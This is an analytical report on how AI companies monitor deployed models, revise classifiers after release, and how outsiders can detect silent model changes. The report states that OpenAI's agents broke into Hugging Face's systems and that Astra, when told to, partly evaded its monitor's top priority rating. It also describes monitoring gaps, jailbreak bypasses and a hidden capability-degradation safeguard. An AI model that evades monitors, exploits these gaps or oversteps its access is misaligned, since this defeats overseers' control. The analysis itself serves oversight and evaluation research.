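If the problem looks severe, the monitor can pause or end the conversation automatically. ChatGPT and Codex users may then be able to review what the agent did and decide whether it should continue, still under monitoring. In the API, which developers use to build Astra into their own software, the task stops and can't resume. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

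OpenAI applies this monitoring to all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, but the control is weaker on some interfaces. Some requests through the Responses API, a developer interface, have no lasting identifier linking them to earlier requests, so the monitor can check each one and send an alert but can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it. An agent that goes wrong gradually over twenty such requests would be harder to catch. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement may also get no detailed explanation for a pause, and OpenAI presumably has less evidence to judge whether the alarm was false.

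Inside OpenAI, a similar monitor covers all tool-using Astra work, including training runs and evaluations, and pages staff who can stop a workload. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its internal controls and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. Anthropic's internal coverage is less complete. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures, offline monitoring still doesn't cover some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters.

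A monitor that pages people has to rank problems as well as detect them. In OpenAI's system, only problems rated P0, the highest priority, page the security team. When OpenAI told Astra to misbehave without being caught, Astra had some success in avoiding a P0 rating. A high-recall monitor built for the test environment caught nearly every attempt when given the full record, so the record usually contained the evidence. The production system has to work across every kind of task and can't page someone for each doubtful action. OpenAI expects its priority ratings to become more precise, which will require further changes to the live system.

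### Different limits for different users

Some adjustments apply to individual accounts. For higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that the standard policy allows, and the monitors take in more context. Vetted defenders get a looser configuration, so the same question can face three different sets of controls depending on which account sends it.

Activity on an account can make it higher risk. OpenAI's examples include repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. The thresholds vary by product, and OpenAI says they will keep changing. Developers who build apps on its models can give OpenAI an identifier for each user, so OpenAI can restrict one abuser without cutting off the whole app.

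This makes published scores harder to interpret. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers at the stricter boundary for biology and 0.970 on dual-use questions at the standard boundary, but the two scores aren't comparable because the stricter policy counts more answers as unsafe. Outside testing is also harder, because a researcher who sends hundreds of exploit requests could trigger the stricter boundary partway through and unknowingly average results from two configurations.

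### Published figures for monitors

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports the complete misuse monitor's recall on a difficult test set of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators, and synthetic examples.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Check on the answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one in five of the cyber cases. Recall on ordinary traffic may well be higher, since OpenAI deliberately made the test set hard. If the overall figure counts anything caught at either stage, the prompt check found almost nothing in cybersecurity that the answer check missed, but added about five percentage points in biology.

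OpenAI gives no precision or false positive rate beside these figures, so a reader can't tell how much harmless work the monitor also stopped. OpenAI's images card reports that the biology monitor's recall and precision in a test on 772 images were comparable to those of the text system, but it gives neither number. By contrast, Anthropic's production figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 measures only overblocking.

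### What the number of flags can't show

An invented example shows why recall and the false positive rate both matter when a company adjusts a control. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Users complain, and the company cuts the false positive rate to 0.075%. Recall might stay at 95% or fall to 90%.

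| Per day | Before | After, recall still 95% | After, recall down to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | about 50,000 | about 7,500 | about 7,500 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total flags | about 50,095 | about 7,595 | about 7,590 |

Total flags fall by about 85% in both cases. The difference between them is five flags a day, far less than the ordinary random variation in a count of 7,500. A company that monitored only its flags would see the same success in both cases, even though missed harmful requests had doubled in one. Precision barely helps to distinguish them, at 1.25% in one case and 1.19% in the other.

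Reviewing a random sample of the requests that passed wouldn't settle it quickly either. With ten misses among nearly ten million requests, reviewers would have to read about a million to expect to find one. A labelled test set works much better. On 1,000 harmful examples, the first version would catch about 950 and the second about 900, a difference too large to be due to chance. But attackers change their methods, and the examples have to resemble what they are currently sending.

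A rate of one harmful request in 100,000 is low but plausible for a serious category. For harassment, which is much more common, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its policy before any filter acted.

Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. Some of that increase probably comes from better detection, and some probably comes from blocking legitimate work, since OpenAI warns in the same passage about friction for harmless users. The figure alone can't show how much comes from each.

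### Why companies adjust often, and how that can go wrong

Companies need to keep updating their controls after release, or newly discovered jailbreaks will stay open. Anthropic acknowledged in its May 2025 report on its safeguards that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt. AISI's repeated success in attacking GPT-5.6 is further evidence that controls need updating.

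Overblocking is also a good reason to adjust safeguards, since a defender who can't test a patch may leave a real system exposed. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI often launches with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production, which seems sensible when nobody yet knows how people will use the model.

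Commercial pressure mostly favours loosening safeguards. Blocked customers complain and may leave, safety checks use expensive computing power, and missed harm usually produces no complaint. Each small relaxation can look reasonable alone. If ten successive changes each lowered recall by half a percentage point, the invented classifier above would go from 95% to 90% and miss twice as many harmful requests. On a test set of 1,000 harmful examples, each change would affect only about five results, which staff could easily dismiss as noise. They would notice the drift if they also compared every new version with the one from release day, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

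This argument about incentives doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has weakened a control to please customers. OpenAI's tighter cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 are evidence that a company will sometimes accept the friction. But internal checks can fail for a long time even without commercial pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so these platforms produced no flags to investigate. A daily test request designed to trigger the classifiers would have exposed the fault.

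## What did Claude Fable 5 show about controls that change after release?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed the model's safeguards at least four times in the next two months. It explained the main changes publicly, sometimes with figures, so outsiders can follow them more closely than most changes to controls on deployed systems.

### A deliberately strict launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training a copy of a model on its answers), and frontier AI development. When a user of Anthropic's apps triggered a classifier in one of the first three areas, they saw a notice and got an answer from Claude Opus 4.8.

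Anthropic admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. The biology classifier blocked almost every biology query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so it might give a weapons maker help that was unavailable elsewhere. Dangerous requests can also look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to start with a crude one and let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

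The system card has more evidence about the cyber safeguards. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts (about 99% recall), but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually done some work before the flag. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards. AISI tested the final launch version and got answers to single harmful questions within hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it couldn't reliably complete long tasks.

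Another tester, Trajectory Labs, had developed a jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. So a result from one version, good or bad, may not hold for the next.

The complaints were mostly about harmless requests. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of sessions ran without a fallback. That figure includes sessions from many people who never ask about biology or security. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

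The protein question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier without announcing it, but one user's experience can't establish that. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memory and files, so the same question can get different results under the same settings.

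Nobody could have predicted these complaints from the card's test of needless refusals. Fable 5 declined 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai. But the test counted refusals, and a request that falls back to Opus usually still gets an answer. The prompts also came from sensitive policy areas, which may include few ordinary questions about proteins. Anthropic calls the Fable results in this part of the card a snapshot from early June, because it updates classifiers and system prompts on a different schedule from its models.

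### The safeguard users couldn't see

Unlike the other safeguards, the one on frontier AI development at first had Fable keep answering flagged requests itself, but less effectively and without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the card, which lists three methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction (with a steering vector), or applying a light form of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning).

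Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least about 30% of their requests would have been affected. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower that share, but the overall figure is still a poor measure of the effect on them.

Anthropic said it restricted the work because Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical control would also stop people willing to ignore the terms. Anthropic gives no separate reason in the passage for hiding the restriction. A likely reason is that a rule-breaker could learn from a visible block which requests to reword. Anthropic does worry about this kind of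 probing, and says on its support page that it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

The safeguard's existence was public from the first day, on page 13 of the card. Users just couldn't tell when it was acting on their own requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected the objections:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion".
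- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
- Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about scientists who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

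Goldman also notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so some of them already distrusted the company.

The most important objection for published evaluations came from people worried about benchmarking. An academic who got a weak answer about training infrastructure could not have known whether the model was bad at the task or performing below its ability, and could have published a wrong result in good faith.

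Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake by hiding it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that training can't guarantee how a model will behave once a company adds controls. It says companies should take guarantees about the running system as seriously as their model specs, the documents that describe intended behaviour. The Fable case supports this argument well, since a layer outside the model's normal operation would have made it give deliberately worse answers, even though it was trained to be helpful.

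Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that "we made the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Flagged requests about frontier AI development now fall back openly to an Opus model.

The card's changelog for 11 June records the switch, but the rewritten passage omits the list of hidden methods and the traffic estimate. To find them, a reader needs a copy of the old text, such as Willison's. API developers can also see more than before. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a blocked request returns the category of the classifier that blocked it, so customers can count the blocks of each kind.

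### The suspension

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work.

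This comparison is decent evidence that the outputs in the report weren't unusually dangerous. It's weaker evidence about the technique, because the report covers only what Amazon's researchers tried. If the same prompting also worked on harder targets, it might have unlocked abilities that the weaker models lack. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier to target the reported behaviour. The government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic then did so. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with the cloud platforms to follow.

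The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction, the model may give information that Anthropic considers too vague to help an attacker. However, the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure the classifier's recall on cyber misuse in general. Its statistical precision also depends on the number of attempts, which the post doesn't give in its main text. To be 95% confident that the true block rate is above 99%, a tester would need about 300 attempts, all of them blocked, and more if any got through.

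### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor depends on what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. Suppose that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and that undisguised harmful requests score above 0.8. If the company sets the blocking threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.8, the margin is the range between the two. If an attacker rewords a harmful request and its score falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the classifier still blocks it, but a better disguise that lowers the score to 0.45 gets through.

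These numbers are invented, but they show why a wide margin helps against jailbreaks as well as ordinary mistakes. A wide margin also annoys more people. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch.

After Fable returned, Anthropic published a follow-up post that sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic aims to block both categories. Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, overlaps heavily with the margin, so Fable allows many of these requests but also blocks a large fraction. Benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws, and Anthropic regards blocks there as errors.

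One of these boundaries can move without any change to the classifier. Anthropic wants to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, they can find more vulnerabilities, so a block that was correct in July may be a false positive by December.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works in a similar way. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and combines scores for how much capability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated 0. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that bypass should score at or near 0, yet it was enough to take two models offline for more than two weeks. This mismatch is a good argument for a shared scale, although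 Anthropic has an interest in one that rates this case as minor.

### What CAISI's tests add

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders rarely get to test a control before and after it changes. CAISI could in principle have compared the two versions directly.

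The public learns much less from this than CAISI presumably did. Anthropic reports the verdict in its own words, without methods or figures, and describes both versions in the same terms, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier is stronger than the old one or how much more harmless work it blocks. If anything, praise for the old version supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeats the verdict and the 99% figure but attributes both to Anthropic, so the article doesn't independently confirm either.

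The government's decision to lift the export controls is some corroboration, because the government knew of Amazon's report and had worked with Anthropic on the fix. But governments can lift export controls for reasons unrelated to test results. AISI's interim findings are more informative about robustness because they describe what the testers achieved and roughly how long it took. Those findings apply to the launch safeguards, though, and AISI's attacks might work better or worse against the July classifier.

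### Rebuilding the biology classifier

In early August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The work took several weeks and had five steps:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones, and described harmless uses in much more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules.
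4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research while allowing more harmless ones.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now see far fewer, and clinicians should get more help. Fable still falls back for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research or drug development.

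If the new classifier still catches every harmful request that the old one caught, and both were tested on the same mix of requests, then at least 85% of the old classifier's fallbacks were unnecessary and its precision on that mix was at most 15%. This is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost all of biology. However, as the earlier example of a loosened control showed, a fall in flags can't show whether recall also fell. The main text of Anthropic's post describes recall only with the words "generally trigger".

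The smaller safety margin could also make the classifier easier to fool with disguised requests, even if it catches just as many plainly worded dangerous questions as before. A disguise no longer has to make a request look as harmless to get it through. Better training can offset this, and Anthropic says the new version is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. Testing whether the new version is easier to fool would require attacking both versions with the same jailbreaks.

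The change also reached different platforms at different times. According to Anthropic's support page, it took effect on Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on 6 August, the day before the announcement, and Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were to follow. A version of the page that mentions September 2026 still lists those three as pending, so either the rollout took more than three weeks or nobody had updated that line. Customers using "Fable 5" in mid-August could therefore have had different biology safeguards depending on which company they bought it from.

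By then Anthropic had also changed the fallback model for biology from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, while cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8. This probably made unnecessary blocks less of a problem for users. But dangerous biology questions that trigger a fallback are now answered by a different model with its own safeguards, so the launch tests with Opus 4.8 no longer apply to those answers.

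### Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Its cyber safeguards now allow the source-code searches described earlier, but they are stricter in another respect, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that is more capable at cyber tasks.

Some of what the July classifier blocked may therefore have been allowed two months later. The Amazon bypass got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and if the researchers were working from source code, Fable 5.1 might do the same on request. The exploit demonstration would still be prohibited. The change shows how quickly a company can revise what it treats as misuse and what it treats as ordinary work. It doesn't mean that the July decision was wrong, since Anthropic had always described the behaviour as low-risk.

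Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is an odd baseline, because the July classifier flagged harmless requests more often than the launch version did. Unless Anthropic had already refined the July version, customers who switched in September should have noticed a bigger improvement than the comparison implies.

In the card's summary, Anthropic also says it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so this does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, "high."

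Access to the Mythos version also widened beyond the Glasswing partners. A verification programme now gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic plans a similar route for cybersecurity.

By September the support page listed the biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers as having the lowest false positive rates, but it gave no figures. The cyber classifier presumably had the highest false positive rate of the four.

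### What Anthropic published about each change

The last column of this table refers to the main text of the post that announced the change. If the change appears in a system card or on the support page, the column refers instead to the changelog, the summary or that page.

| Change | Direction | Stated reason | Figure | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June: AI-development safeguard made visible | Hidden degradation replaced by an open fallback | Wrong tradeoff | None for the new version | Error rates, threshold |
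| 30 June: new cyber classifier | Stricter | Bypass reported by Amazon | Over 99% of uses of that technique blocked | Number of attempts, margin of error, recall on other attacks, threshold, size of the rise in false positives |
| 6 August: new biology classifier | Looser | Too many harmless questions blocked | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Recall before and after, threshold |
| By 7 August: biology fallbacks go to Opus 5 | More capable substitute | None | None | Date of the switch |
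| 1 September: Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards | Source-code searches allowed, wider margin | More capable model | None in the summary, though the card has sections on coverage and robustness | Size of the fall in false positives |

For each of Fable 5's two new classifiers, Anthropic published a figure for the improvement but none for the downside. When it tightened the cyber classifier, it gave a figure for what the classifier caught but only a sentence about the extra false positives. When it loosened the biology classifier, it gave a figure for the fallbacks it had removed but only a sentence about what the classifier still caught.

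The launch card gave a baseline for the cyber classifier, which flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic may have repeated that test on the July version, but the relaunch post reports only the result for Amazon's technique. Anthropic published a full card with new safeguard tests for Fable 5.1, which was a new model, but covered Fable 5's replacement classifiers in blog posts.

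## Can an outsider tell whether the evaluated system is the one being served?

Nobody outside the major developers can currently confirm from public information that the evaluated system is the one being served. An outsider would have to connect the model name the API returns, the exact version the developer tested, and the usage policy that governed that version. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection the chain of custody. In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, they found no complete chain at any of the nine developers they examined.

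### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on 29 questions about what they disclose after release. The questions cover version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Four more questions apply to hosts, the companies that run other developers' models for customers, and the study covered seven hosts. The study relied only on public documents and what anyone with a standard developer account could see. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37.

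| What an outsider can find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to pin a version that won't change | 5 |
| A public list of which version each alias points to | 2 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| The evaluated version, named by a fixed identifier that customers can call | 1 |
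| A way to match the served system to its evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies run and publish safety tests, and six of the nine also document substantial re-evaluation for major releases. But they leave out the information that would connect a test to a running system.

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but they record launches and price changes much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. The paper is inconsistent about how many developers document behaviour changes to individual versions, giving both three and four. Chatbots are even harder to follow, because none of the seven companies that run one discloses which dated snapshot is behind it. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog.

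Anthropic comes closest to fully linking its published evaluations to the model it serves. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model in its documentation has had an identifier that always refers to the same snapshot, and the Claude Opus 4.7 card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed, so they don't all describe the model that customers get.

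The zero for matching a served system to its evaluation depends on a strict standard. A reader who trusts Anthropic can already match a fixed Opus 4.7 identifier to its system card. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for this because the API's model name is only the provider's own statement, and customers have no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones that were evaluated. This standard is right for a claim about verification, but no company could have met it through better documentation alone. The zero therefore reflects a missing technical mechanism and doesn't imply that all nine companies are equally opaque.

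The study has other limitations, most of which it acknowledges. One person did all the scoring. An independent audit checked the scores against the evidence, but no second rater scored the companies separately, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, so some of the answers for Meta are unknown. The study also stresses that a low score means a lack of public evidence, and that a company may keep excellent internal records. It cites documents accessed in May 2026, before the Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra cards came out.

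### GPT-5 and GPT-5.6

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as their worked example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Its card gives safety scores by category for several variants, and OpenAI gets credit for re-evaluating major releases and for comparing versions. An auditor who tries to use those scores runs into trouble almost immediately:

1. The card calls the evaluated systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are family names, and the systems behind them can change.
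2. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores.
3. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so the auditor can't tell which revision governed the tested system.
4. The auditor could try to repeat the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service to benchmark competing systems.

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 was better documented, but users couldn't tell from the name which version they were using. ChatGPT's chats used the August version while Codex and ChatGPT Work used the July version, both under the same name. The same was true of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI disclosed this, published a new card that distinguishes the versions by month, repeated its capability tests and reached the same risk ratings as before.

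A month is still less precise than a snapshot identifier, since a company could release two versions in one month. Readers who don't know about the distinction may also apply the August version's self-harm result to Codex. The model that the August version replaced was also a revision under an older name, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Names that move and names that differ between hosts

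Some aliases change by design. According to the companies' documentation, Google's auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, and Anthropic's convenience aliases "update over time". The hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. A customer who reads the documentation at least knows that the model may change. Outsiders can trace the changes behind DeepSeek's alias only because the company kept release notes.

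The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure adds default content filtering that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a prompt sent to the same GPT-5 weights can get a refusal on one service and an answer on the other. Hosts can also store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, a technique called quantization that can alter answers. Together AI, the only host in the study that discloses this setting for each model, serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights.

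Developers and cloud platforms may also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock's listed end date was 143 days later. For a model from Cohere, the gap was about eleven months. A regulator who saw that the developer had retired a model could wrongly conclude that nobody was still using it.

Even a pinned version on the developer's own API can behave differently from one week to the next. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. The problem went undetected for weeks, so no changelog could have recorded it during that time.

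### What a content hash can prove

A content hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the string, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version months later.

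No other company in the study offers this, but Abraham and Bucknall reasonably treat its availability as evidence that fixed, identifiable versions are practical in a commercial service. A developer could also publish a hash of secret weights without revealing anything useful about them.

A hash covers only the files used to compute it. If OpenAI published a hash of Astra's weights and every server had a matching copy, OpenAI could still change the system prompt, raise a classifier's threshold or apply a stricter refusal boundary to an account without changing the hash. Including those settings in the hash would solve part of the problem, but the hash would then change with every adjustment and would show only that something had changed.

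Customers also have to trust that the server answering them is running the version with the stated hash. To confirm this, they would need attested serving, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of what it is running.

### Looking for changes from outside

An outsider can test for changes without the provider's help. The basic method is to send a fixed set of prompts, save the answers, send the same prompts again later, and test whether both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Comparing the answers word for word wouldn't work, because language models generate text partly at random and an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently.

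*You've Changed* (2025) describes a version of this test that uses whole texts. The model writes fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and the tester measures features of the writing and compares their distributions. A practical problem is that the provider may change the model while the tester is still collecting texts.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which looks only at the first token (a word or part of one) of each answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, the model picks the token with the highest score. For most prompts, one token scores clearly higher than the rest, so the first token is always the same. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are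 practically tied for the highest score. Tiny variations in the computation then decide which one the model picks, and a small change to the model can break the tie.

The method has four steps:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each one 50 times, to record how often each token appears.
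3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. For each prompt, measure the distance between the old and new token frequencies. Average the five distances and flag a change if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose a prompt originally gave "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. The distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's frequency. If three new answers are all "yes", the distance is 0.5. If two are "yes" and one is "no", it is about 0.17. An unchanged model will give three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance, so its average distance is 0.25. A model that now always gives the same answer to each of these prompts will score 0.5 on every one. One prompt is therefore not enough to reliably distinguish the two models, but an unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of five prompts only about once in a thousand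 checks.

### Cost and detection power

Each B3IT check takes fifteen very short requests. At the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. For most of the commercial services tested, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tested how well B3IT detected changes to nine open models with up to nine billion parameters. They changed the weights by known amounts, through extra training, adding random noise or removing some weights. B3IT's AUC was 0.9, meaning it would score a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For models with a single step of extra training, a very small change, the AUC was still 0.87. The best competing method that also used only the model's output reached 0.61 at the same cost as B3IT, and 0.88 at $67 a year.

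These results are impressive for the price, but an auditor would need more than an AUC of 0.9. Hourly monitoring means 8,760 tests a year, so even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each service. In live use, the researchers therefore counted a change only if the measurements stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four days.

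The benchmark also includes only changes to weights, not to classifiers, thresholds or routing rules, so its detection rates don't apply to most of the controls that companies adjust after release.

### What live monitoring has found

Over 23 days, B3IT detected eight lasting changes across 53 commercial endpoints (each endpoint is one model at one provider). Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different model with fourteen billion. Customers still typed the same model name, even though it included a version number.

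A larger study used log probabilities, which some APIs return as a measure of the model's probability for each possible token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared the average log probabilities in neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged only jumps at least twelve standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

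The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anybody can download a fixed copy.

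The researchers found no suspected changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined observation time of 6.9 years. At the study's average rate, they should have seen about six. This is good evidence that these endpoints were more stable than average, but we can infer very little from it about OpenAI's safety controls, because the letter "x" should not trigger any classifier.

Both methods can monitor only some models. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities that one method needs. B3IT found usable border inputs on up to 78% of the endpoints in its wider survey, but it couldn't work on two that hide the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first token the model produces. The 53 endpoints it monitored were also cheap, at an average of $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

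### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

The methods above compare a service with its own earlier behaviour. If a trusted copy of the model exists, an auditor can compare the service with that instead. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models and might secretly substitute cheaper ones. When asked to pick a letter, number or colour at random, each model tends to favour certain answers, which help identify it. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API.

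The cost analysis covers four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For each model, the method was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents.

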